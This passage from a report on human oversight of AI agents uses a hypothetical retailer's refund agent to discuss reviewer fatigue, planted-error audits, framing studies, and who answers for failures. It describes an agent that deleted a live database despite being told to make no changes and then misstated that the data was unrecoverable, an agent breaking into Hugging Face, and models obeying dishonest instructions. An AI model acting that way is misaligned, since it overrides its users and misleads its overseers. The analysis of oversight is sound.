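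The agent wrote the reason, so a clerk who reads only that line can judge whether the agent's account makes sense, but she has to open the photographs to see whether the lining is torn. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The retailer could hide the agent's reason until the clerk has looked at the evidence, which would take longer but make it harder for her to approve without thinking.

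According to a case in IMDA's framework, CodeBuddy, the Chinese technology company Tencent's agent for programmers, explains complicated commands in plain language before a programmer approves them. For a command that backs up a database, it describes where the copy will go and confirms that the original will not change. This helps people who can't read the command, but they would not notice if the explanation were wrong. Programmers can approve some commands permanently, though CodeBuddy requires fresh approval if a later command looks riskier than the one they allowed.

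For a simple action, the reviewer only needs to approve or reject. For a complicated one, IMDA suggests letting her edit the agent's plan before it goes ahead. For example, a clerk could cut the £285 refund to £140 if the customer returned only one of two items. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason. It should require one for approvals as well as rejections, because if only rejections need a reason, approving takes less effort.

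The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default. At the retailer, a large refund proposed on a Saturday night would wait until a clerk is back at work.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. If the agent gets 2% of large refunds wrong, a clerk may approve 49 correct ones in a row and reasonably expect the next to be correct. Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many warnings or requests that they stop reading them, even if they don't particularly trust the system. Sending the clerk fewer requests should reduce her fatigue, but she may still trust the agent too much.

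A clerk may also skip checks without any bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, models a rational worker who weighs the effort of checking against what she personally gains from it. The clerk spends the five minutes checking but it is the employer who loses the £285, so she may check less than the employer would like, even when the AI has made the work better on average. In the model, tiny differences in how well people can verify an answer lead to sharply different behaviour, so one clerk might check everything while another of nearly equal skill checks almost nothing.

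Better AI can make this problem worse. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggests that companies may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check an AI as it becomes more reliable. In the refund agent's case, each review costs £1.50 in clerk time. If one refund in 50 is wrong, a clerk who catches every mistake spends £75 of time per mistake. If a new model makes only one mistake in 200, finding each one costs £300, as much as the average large refund.

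### What a low override rate means

IMDA recommends that companies train reviewers to recognise common faults, such as an agent referring to an outdated policy, and make sure reviewers know enough about the subject to judge. X0PA, which sells AI agents for recruitment, teaches its customers' recruiters that the agents may misread unusual career paths. The retailer could show its clerks twenty refunds that the agent got wrong.

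IMDA also advises companies to audit the reviewers by tracking two numbers. One is the override rate, which is how often people reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate can come from clerks who approve everything or from a good agent. If clerks reject only refunds that are wrong, then:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that the clerks catch

Suppose the clerks reject 0.8% of large refunds. The agent might be wrong 0.8% of the time and the clerks catch every error, or it might be wrong 2% of the time and they catch 40% of errors, or 8% of the time and they catch 10%. Clerks also reject some valid refunds by mistake, which raises the override rate and can make careless reviewers look vigilant.

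The other number is the response time. A clerk who approves a £285 refund in eight seconds has probably not opened the photographs. But a slow response proves little, because she may have been away from her desk. The retailer could use response times only to find approvals that were too quick to be real reviews.

IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. When errors are rare, this comparison has to cover a long period. If four clerks share the 100 large requests each day, each handles 125 in a five-day week. Even a clerk who catches every error would find nothing to reject in about one week in twelve.

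#### Planted errors

The retailer can test whether the low override rate reflects a good agent or inattentive clerks by putting known errors in the queue. It could take 50 old requests that the agent got wrong, change the names, and add two a day for five weeks. The payment system would block the money if a clerk approved one. If the clerks reject 20 of the 50, they catch about 40% of errors, although with so few tests the true share could be roughly 26% to 54%. Marsh can then divide the 0.8% override rate on real requests by 40% to estimate that the agent is wrong about 2% of the time.

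This estimate will probably overstate how well the clerks check requests. The retailer knows about its old errors because somebody spotted them, so they are likely to be easier to spot than the ones nobody noticed. Planting two errors a day also doubles the number of wrong requests in the queue, which may keep the clerks more alert than usual. That added alertness is a good reason to continue the tests permanently.

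The retailer should tell the clerks that it runs such tests, without saying when, and use the results mainly to improve the screen and the workload. If it uses the results to discipline clerks, they will start rejecting valid refunds to be safe.

### Does it matter if the AI is an "employee"?

IMDA warns that human-like design can also influence reviewers. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested one form of this, the practice of describing an AI agent as an employee. Of the 1,261 HR and finance managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The managers came from the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

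About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five documents containing planted errors, with 20 minutes to get through as many as they could. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly told each manager that the drafts came from one of three sources: an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex who reported to the manager. The analysis covers the 813 managers who completed the experiment and passed an attention check.

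In the full sample, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on a chart. The table shows the averages for the AI tool label. The figures for the AI employee label are those averages plus the estimated effect.

| | All managers, AI tool | All managers, AI employee | Agents on chart, AI tool | Agents on chart, AI employee |
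|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Flagged passages that were real errors | 70% | 68% | 70% | 62% |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability they gave themselves | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they gave the AI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

In the subgroup, requests for further review therefore rose by 44%, and about nine percentage points of accountability moved away from the manager.

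In the March draft, the share of errors these managers caught fell from 37% to 30%, or by about 19%. Reports of the paper usually say that they caught 16% fewer errors, but the 16% is a fall in a combined score that also counts false alarms. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* says that the version published in July still gives about 16%. Heil (2026) gives 17% from a later reading in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, and BCG has published 18%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

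#### Passing the work on

Almost everyone (98% of the AI tool group) wanted a further review when it was free, so the researchers also offered a version with stakes, in which managers who asked for help gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more.

Wiles told HRD that managers in the subgroup were "just kind of kicking it down the road". But some may have asked for help because they knew they had not checked well. Managers in this subgroup had caught fewer errors, so they had more reason to ask, and their requests matched their performance better than those of managers who thought they were reviewing a tool's work.

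A further review might make up for the weaker checking. Two reviewers who each independently catch 30% of errors would together catch 51%, more than the 37% that one manager caught under the AI tool label. In practice they would catch fewer, because an error that is hard for one to spot is often hard for the other. The company would also pay for twice the time. Heil notes that the researchers did not observe any later review or the final quality of the documents.

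#### How far to trust the subgroup

Bedard registered the experiment three days before it was due to begin (*AI Framing and Review Behavior*, 2026). The public entry lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes. According to the entry, the researchers would balance the groups by field, how often managers review others' work, and how often they use AI. The entry does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that this subgroup was not the main one in the preregistration. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance, so the result needs to be replicated.

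The subgroup is also small, with only about 60 managers for each label if 23% of the 813 belonged to it. Its differences from the other managers in errors caught and requests for review were significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference in accountability was significant only at the weaker 10% level. Its members also tended to work in larger companies and in less senior posts. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI could explain the result, and none of them produced the same pattern.

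The descriptions of the AI also differed in how long managers had worked with it. Finance managers in the AI tool group read that they had "recently started using" it, while those given ALEX-3 read that it had been on their team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than an assistant they already know. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and the subgroup did not check his work less carefully, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

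Three of the four researchers on the March draft work for the BCG Henderson Institute, part of BCG, which sells advice on AI. It isn't obvious which result BCG would prefer, since this one discourages a practice that some AI vendors promote, but a striking finding is better publicity than a null one. The draft reports the null result, whereas BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) presents the 18% as a finding from more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup.

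Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write on the institute's website that their experiment found humanising AI can "erode professional identity and trust". The March draft supports this only with correlations from the survey. The label had no significant effect on how much managers worried about their jobs.

The 41% matters more to the retailer than the label does. The retailer can easily avoid calling the refund agent "Alex", but managers missed more than half of the errors even when they believed they were checking a tool's output. Wiles and colleagues recommend that any company that does use such names should also give each agent a human owner and set minimum standards for review.

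### Other evidence from workplaces

*Work AI Index 2026*, a survey of 6,000 full-time digital workers by the software company Glean, suggests that many people knowingly skip checks. According to Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, 69% of the AI users admitted to passing on output they could not stand behind. This ranged from work they could not explain if asked to answers they believed were wrong, which is much more serious. The workers also reported spending 6.4 hours a week giving AI context, comparing and verifying its output, and correcting its mistakes, so many evidently do check but run out of time or patience.

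*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine three ways of overseeing agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering them by setting the task and permissions in advance. The institute concludes that all three are necessary and that each has limits. Because agents act fast and across many systems, a small mistake can spread before anyone sees it. A clerk who approves an agent's refunds at a checkpoint has an easier job than these scientists, because the agent waits for her decision.

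Neither source measured what share of errors people catch, so the 41% is the better starting point for the retailer's calculation.

### What the clerks would catch

The agent proposes 100 large refunds a day, and two of them are wrong, at an average of £300. The table compares perfect clerks with clerks who do as well as the managers in the experiment.

| | Catch every error | Catch 41% | Catch 30% |
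|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds stopped a day | 2 | 0.82 | 0.6 |
| Money saved | £600 | £246 | £180 |
| Cost of the clerks' time | £150 | £150 | £150 |
| Net gain | £450 | £96 | £30 |
| Wrong refunds still paid | £0 | £354 | £420 |

At 41%, the checkpoint is only just worth having. Below 25%, it would cost more than it saves. The retailer would also lose £354 a day on large refunds that a clerk approved, almost as much as the £360 it loses on small refunds that nobody checks. The total is about £714 a day, or £261,000 a year, and Marsh's grant includes only half of it. She and the finance director should correct the figure and sign again.

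Rejecting valid requests may matter as much as approving wrong ones. If the clerks reject only 3% of the 98 valid requests, they turn away about three honest customers a day while stopping 0.8 wrong refunds.

The clerks may do better than the managers did. A clerk has five minutes to answer one question about each request, and she can look up the order, while a manager who read all five documents had four minutes for each. But all the documents in the experiment contained errors, whereas only one large refund in 50 is wrong, and it is harder to stay alert for rare errors. The retailer will know how well its clerks check only after it has planted some errors.

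### Fewer checkpoints and more monitoring

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who has to review 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves its requests to freeze customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. The error occurred earlier, when the agent based its plan on something it had inferred about the customer, so the fix belongs at that step. At the retailer, a clear definition of "unused" in the returns policy could prevent more wrong refunds than another clerk would catch.

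IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent once a company has many. It recommends adding automated monitoring, such as alerts when an agent tries to open something it has no permission for, statistical checks for unusual sequences of actions, and agents that monitor other agents. If the refund agent started accepting worn shoes, software that tracks refunds by product could raise an alert within a day or two, while a clerk who samples 20 small refunds a day might take a week to notice.

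Nobody has established how many requests a reviewer can handle well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The answer is bound to vary with the task. The retailer can look for its own answer by giving the clerks fewer requests for a few weeks and seeing whether they catch more of the planted errors.

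Suppose monitoring software ranks the 100 large refunds by risk and the clerks review only the top 40. In the same total time, they could spend twelve and a half minutes on each instead of five. If the extra time raises their catch rate from 41% to 70%, they will stop more wrong refunds overall only if the software puts at least 59% of the wrong refunds in the top 40, because 70% of 59% is about 41%. If the software chose the 40 at random, the clerks would stop only 0.56 wrong refunds a day instead of 0.82.

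The objection to fewer checkpoints is that monitoring software may miss the same cases as the agent. A customer who lies convincingly about a torn lining produces a request that looks normal in every statistic, and a second agent that uses the same model may accept the lie too. The 60 refunds that no clerk sees would then have no real check. Even a tired clerk sometimes notices something that nobody thought to measure, such as the same carpet in photographs from three customers.

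A clerk's approval of a payment is weak evidence that she checked it properly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that a reviewer may be formally in the loop without the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to oversee anything. In that case, a recorded review does little to show that the organisation could have detected or stopped the harm. Fewer requests would give the clerk more time, but she also needs a supervisor who does not complain whenever she holds up a payment.

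Before taking the risk, Marsh could have the software rank the requests for a month while the clerks still review all 100 without seeing the ranking. If fewer than 59% of the wrong refunds they find are in the software's top 40, she should leave the grant as it is. A higher share would not be enough to justify changing it, because the clerks may miss the same wrong refunds that the software ranks as safe. So before changing the grant, she should also have an experienced clerk spend longer on a random sample of the other 60 requests.

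## Blaming the AI, and blaming the nearest employee

Suppose the refund agent refunds customers for worn shoes for a week before anyone stops it, which costs an extra £12,600. When the director asks what went wrong, one manager says the agent misread the policy. But software can't bear any consequences, and a person connected it to the payment system. Another manager blames the clerk who checked that week's sample of small refunds for not raising the alarm sooner, although she had no say in how the agent works.

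### The agent as an excuse

In *Don't Blame the Bot*, Trent (2026) says that explanations such as "the agent emailed the wrong customer" or "the agent went rogue" now turn up in meetings and reviews of failures. He replies that if a company deploys a system, people at the company created the conditions for whatever it does.

An article on AIhub objects to the phrase "autonomous behaviour" because it sounds like a cause but doesn't identify anyone. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, someone set up the permissions that let it. An investigator who stops at "the agent decided" never asks who that was.

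This answer is too simple for some cases. Nobody at OpenAI gave its agent permission to break into Hugging Face. Chesterman (*They can book trips and manage work projects*, 2026) thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. The refund agent is an easy case by this standard, since it refunds £38 for a pair of shoes under a grant that Marsh signed.

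Data & Society uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what the agent does. When an agent reaches a goal by dishonest means, the person who set the goal can truthfully say she never chose those means, even if she hoped for them.

### The die-roll experiments

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60.

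In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported their own rolls. The other three had a machine report for them, and each gave it instructions in a different way.

| How participants reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 1, report a 6" | About 75% |
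| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to report for themselves or use the machine. About half used the machine, whichever kind of instructions it took, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort people feel when they see themselves as dishonest or others see them that way. A participant who writes "if it is a 1, report a 6" has put the lie into words. Choosing example data is more comfortable, because she only picks one of three sets, each showing just five reports for ten rolls. With the dial, she asks for profit without mentioning a false number, and the machine selects false reporting as the way to get it.

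The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect of the dial. Only one of the dial's seven settings was for complete accuracy, so a participant who turned it even slightly towards profit was asking for some cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of counting honest participants.

Vagueness is only part of the explanation. About a quarter of the participants who wrote explicit rules for the machine cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not predicted this. Perhaps lying is easier when a machine reports the false number, even for someone who told it exactly what to report.

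The stakes were a few cents, and nobody had a boss, an auditor or a reputation at work to protect. Earlier research has linked cheating in this task to dodging fares on public transport and to deceptive sales practices, so the results have some bearing on behaviour elsewhere. However, the experiments measured what people asked a machine to do, not whether they blamed it afterwards or whether anyone accepted the excuse.

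#### What a vague goal does at the retailer

Companies often give software a goal without specifying how to reach it. Köbis and colleagues cite ride-sharing algorithms, set to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. An executive who sets such a goal collects the extra revenue without having ordered anyone to create a shortage.

The retailer could do the same by accident. If the director tells Price's team to have the agent "bring down refund costs", the agent might begin to refuse valid claims. If it wrongly refused 45 claims a day, averaging £20 each, the retailer would keep £900 a day, or about £329,000 a year. Most of those customers would not argue over £20. The director's results would improve, and there would be no message telling the agent to cheat customers.

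Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret what they asked for. For the refund agent, whoever sets a target should sign it, as Marsh signed the grant, and should state what the agent may not do to reach it. The report that shows the savings should also show how many refusals clerks reverse, so that a director who has seen reversals triple since the new target can't claim that the agent did it alone.

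#### When the instructions are in plain English

Most people instruct an agent in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as the dial. In a further experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI to report die rolls for them. The participants judged that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the share in the group that wrote rules. Other people who read the same instructions put the share at 40%, so some of the writers may have understated the cheating they asked for.

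There was no good evidence that participants asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income on average and the human to declare 85.0%, a small difference. How people give instructions seems to affect their honesty more than whether they give them to an AI or a human.

The larger difference was in how often agents carried out fully dishonest instructions. Human agents did so only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models did so about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the participant's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

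The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the comparison with people suggests that companies can lose a safeguard without noticing. A clerk who receives a dishonest order can ask her manager to repeat it in writing, and many managers would then drop it. If an AI agent simply obeys the order, nobody makes the manager state it openly.

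MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI makes people feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions they make with it. A manager who says "the agent did it" may therefore be sincere, which makes it more important to decide beforehand what she is accountable for.

### What a panel of experts thought

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked their panel of AI experts to respond to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% of the 29 experts who replied agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral.

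Most of the majority's reasons were about organisations using AI as an excuse to avoid responsibility. Chesterman, a panel member, said that autonomy in the engineering sense differs from autonomy in the moral or legal sense, and that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to shed responsibility. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called the result "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them, and someone profits from what they do.

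Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management rejected treating them this way for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine in other contexts.

The two sides may disagree less than the vote suggests, because the statement can mean two things. Treating an agent as an autonomous decision maker could mean holding it responsible, which leaves the customer with nobody to question, or it could mean planning for the fact that it acts without asking, as Marsh's grant does. Marwala is right that such an arrangement need not fail, and the £50 limit roughly puts Walsh's distinction by stakes into practice.

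The vote only measures opinion, so the arguments are more useful than the percentages. The organisers chose the panel, five people account for the whole 17% who disagreed, and nobody compared companies that treat agents in different ways to see whose governance failed.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

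One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators believed the valve had closed, because a light on the control panel had gone out. But the light went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

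The operators had turned down the water by hand, which made "operator error" an easy verdict. A presidential commission found that their actions had made the accident serious, but it also criticised their training, the plant's procedures and the design of the control room. The operators had made a real mistake, but the people who designed the panel and the training, who were not at the controls that morning, had made that mistake likely.

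A clerk who approves large refunds sees the agent's own reason for each one on her screen, much as the operators saw their light. Unlike them, she can check what she is shown, by opening the photographs. But the retailer uses her as a crumple zone if it gives her a queue that leaves no time to open them and then disciplines her for approving a false claim.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

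The operators at Three Mile Island acted on the reactor, but some office workers have to answer for decisions that a system has already made. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. All had used an AI system in their job for at least three months, and they demonstrated it during the interview. Lee and colleagues found that the systems played three roles.

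| Role of the AI | Who the workers were | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors | The doctor | Check the AI's suggestion and answer for the final decision |
| Arbiter | Five bank employees | The system, which approves or refuses a loan | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Five workers in jobs from chain-store crew to recruitment | In practice the system, whose schedule or recommendation is the default | Follow it, or justify doing something else |

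The bank employees came closest to being in a moral crumple zone. One said that refused customers don't ask the system for the reason: "they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry. Other employees thought the system had misjudged customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but it gave employees few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

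Lee and colleagues call such workers "explainers-of-record" and the underlying problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning workers remain accountable for outcomes the system now decides. (DeBardeleben's similar term, "accountability asymmetry", is about the agent's inability to bear consequences.) The bank employees wanted explanations they could pass on, including what the customer could change to get a different answer.

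A worker can also keep the formal power to decide but find it burdensome to use. A recruiting director said that his team usually goes along with the AI's recommendation, and that only those who disagree with it have to explain why.

#### How far the interviews go

Sixteen interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each AI role appeared mainly in one industry, so they cannot tell whether the bank employees' frustration comes from the AI's role or from banking. Loan officers had to pass on refusals from distant credit departments long before AI. The researchers also did not interview the executives who bought the systems, the designers or the customers, any of whom might have described the division of power differently.

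The systems in the study were also mostly loan-approval, scheduling and diagnostic software, which does much less on its own than an agent that plans its work and sends money. The bank employees describe awkward conversations with customers, not punishment. The study is therefore good evidence that people have to explain decisions they did not control, but weaker evidence that they take the blame for them.

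Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and published their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles, they too found that companies expect workers to defend decisions the AI made. When employees learned nothing new from defending these decisions, having to do so tended to push them into agreeing with the AI.

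That last finding has a practical use. A bank employee who hears the same complaint from ten self-employed customers has learned something about the system, provided she can report it to someone who might act on it. If she can only repeat the refusal, her job will be easier if she believes the refusal is right.

At the retailer, some clerks will have to explain why the agent refused small refunds. They are better placed than the bank employees, because Marsh's grant lets them reconsider any refusal. They should use that power to decide the case afresh, because reading out the agent's reason would put them back in the position of defending it. Marsh should also ask them each week which refusals they found hardest to explain.

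### How responsibility thins out along a workflow

Each case so far has involved one system and one worker, but work done with agents often involves many people. According to SmarterArticles, a conceptual framework published in the academic journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the way people's moral responsibility shrinks with each step of an agent's work.

The footwear fault could easily happen this way. Marsh's policy says shoes must be "unused" but doesn't define the word. An engineer shortens the policy to fit the agent's instructions. The vendor releases a new model that applies the shortened version more leniently. A tester tries it on 300 old requests, of which only a few involve worn shoes, and sees nothing wrong. The clerk who samples 20 small refunds a day notices two bad ones and assumes they are part of the usual 2%.

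Each of these people did something fairly reasonable and can point to somebody else who might have caught the fault. An investigator who divides the blame in proportion may find that every share is too small to matter, although the retailer has lost £12,600. The cascade describes this problem, but the framework is conceptual, so it cannot show how often the problem happens. It does suggest that a company should know who answers for the whole workflow before an investigation begins.

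### One name, or shared responsibility

SmarterArticles points out that the article on the expert panel makes two recommendations that are in tension. One is to name an accountable human for every decision, because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. The other is to govern the whole system, so that the developers, the company that deploys the agent, and the people who decided what it was for also share responsibility.

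SmarterArticles worries that companies will name a responsible person but forget to give a fair account of who controlled what, since naming someone is much easier. A name on a form is also the first thing a court or a newspaper will look for. A company could make a junior manager the owner of 40 agents and consider the problem solved.

Sharing responsibility fits the facts of many accidents better. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, people could question the roles of the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators who had allowed the tests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* takes the difficulty of naming a single culprit as a sign that responsibility needs rethinking. But if responsibility lies with "the system", a customer has no particular person to ask why she didn't get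 her £38.

The two pieces of advice conflict mainly if accountability and blame are the same thing. The retailer can require Marsh to explain what the agent did without assuming that she caused it. Price answers to her for the agent's instructions, and the vendor answers under its contract for changes to the model. Marsh then uses their answers to give the director one explanation. If the engineer shortened the policy carelessly, Marsh can say so, and the engineer's mistake is not a failure on her part.

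It is also too much to hold one person accountable for literally "every decision", since Marsh sees almost none of the agent's decisions. She can answer for the limit, the checks and the choice to keep the agent running, and therefore for the losses she agreed to risk.

This division of work depends on people behaving well after an expensive mistake. A director under pressure may prefer to blame the person whose name is in the register, whatever the register was for. Marsh needs protection that does not rely on the director's goodwill, and the best time to ask for it is before she accepts the role.

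### Whether accountability matches control

Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, calls it "accountability theater" when a human reviewer lacks the time, training or authority to challenge an AI's answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that before deploying a system, a company should ask where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, where accountability for its output will fall, and what the workers there will need.

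For an agent that takes actions, a company can apply these ideas by asking whether each person it plans to hold accountable has the information, authority, time and means to stop the agent before it does harm. Stuff (2026) observes that in many organisations, people are formally "in the loop" but get involved only once a price looks wrong or a customer complains. By then they can correct the damage but not prevent it.

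Applied to the worn shoes and to the large refunds, the question gives different answers for the clerk and for Marsh.

| | The clerk who approves large refunds | Marsh, who signed the £50 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees the order, message and photographs, but not the agent's instructions or its error rate | Gets the weekly check results, and can ask for any record |
| Authority | Can reject the refund in front of her | Can suspend the grant or narrow it |
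| Time | Has about five minutes before each payment | May learn of a fault days after it starts |
| Means to stop the agent | Can hold one payment | Can have the engineer on duty stop it, if enough clerks can take over |

#### The clerk

The retailer can fairly hold the clerk accountable for a single large refund, as long as she really has five minutes to check it. If the photographs clearly show an undamaged coat and she approves the £285 refund without opening them, it can fairly ask her to explain.

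She cannot fairly be held accountable for anything else. She never sees most small refunds, and the few she samples have already been paid. She cannot change the £50 limit or the agent's instructions, and she is not listed in the register as someone who may stop the agent. The manager who asked why she hadn't raised the alarm over the shoes was asking the wrong person, unless somebody had told her how many bad refunds would be unusual and whom to call.

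Even for large refunds, the retailer should be careful about blaming the clerk for each error she misses. If its clerks do as well as the managers in the Wiles experiment, they will miss 59% of the wrong refunds. A company that budgets for these misses cannot treat every one as a personal failing. It can reasonably act if one clerk misses far more planted errors than colleagues with the same workload.

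The retailer could also let any clerk hold all refunds for one type of product until Marsh or Colin Reeve had looked at them. With that power, the clerk who saw two pairs of worn shoes on Monday might have saved most of the £12,600. Clerks would sometimes hold refunds for no good reason, and some customers would wait a few hours longer.

#### The manager

Marsh is a much better person to hold accountable, because she has the authority and can get the records. She learns about faults late, but she chose weekly checks and knew what a delay could cost, so she is accountable for the first week's loss in the same way as the driver who knew about his epilepsy. If she had asked for daily alerts on refunds by product and the director had refused to pay for them, the director would be accountable for part of the delay.

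Marsh can stop the agent, but less easily than the register suggests, because clerks would then have to take over its queue. If the retailer has only the six clerks who share the refunds account, and each spends a full seven and a half hours on requests at five minutes each, they can handle 540 of the 1,000 that arrive daily. The other 460 would join the backlog every day. After two days, Marsh would have over 900 customers waiting and a director asking when she planned to switch the agent back on.

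A partial stop is much easier. Footwear accounts for about 90 small requests a day, which would fill one clerk's shift. If a fault affects only shoes, Marsh therefore has the means to stop the agent, and it is fair to hold her accountable if she knows about the fault and does nothing. But if nobody can narrow the fault down, she can stop the agent only if the retailer finds more clerks or accepts slower refunds.

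#### When the named person fails the test

Failing the test should not remove accountability. Otherwise a manager could protect herself by never asking for the logs. If she could have seen the information but chose not to, she still answers for the result. If she asked for it and somebody refused, that person answers for what followed.

The retailer should therefore record such requests alongside the grant. Marsh can write to the finance director, who countersigned the grant, that six clerks cannot replace the agent. The finance director can then pay for temporary staff in an emergency, or agree in writing that refunds will take several days longer whenever Marsh stops the agent. If the finance director does neither, and Marsh later leaves a faulty agent running because nobody can take over its work, the director should question both Marsh and the finance director.

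## Who answered in real incidents

The retailer can question Marsh and the finance director because it recorded beforehand what each had agreed to. After a real incident, the public usually learns what the agent did but much less about who allowed it. Useful questions for comparing incidents are who gave the agent its access, who owned it, how the action was traced, how long that took, who accepted responsibility, and what changed. Replit, Amazon and Anthropic have each publicly answered some of these questions.

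### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he could not recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

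The deletion was easy to trace because Lemkin was working with the agent himself. He posted screenshots of the conversation, in which the agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The setup is more informative. The agent could alter the live database while the application was still under development, and no software enforced Lemkin's ban on changes, which existed only in the conversation.

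Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X within days that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, a written review of what went wrong. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Masad also said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

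Masad treated the deletion as a fault in the product, which only Replit could fix, rather than blaming Lemkin for trusting an agent with live data. But apologising carried little risk, because the incident affected one customer and the data was recovered. The case is little guide to what Replit would do if it faced a large claim for damages.

### Amazon and the Kiro coding tool

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption that customers could notice. Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make changes to the affected system. Amazon published a reply the next day. The table compares the newspaper's account with that reply and Amazon's comments to the newspaper.

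| | Financial Times, citing employees and others | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13 hours, in a system that shows customers their costs | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions |
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand |
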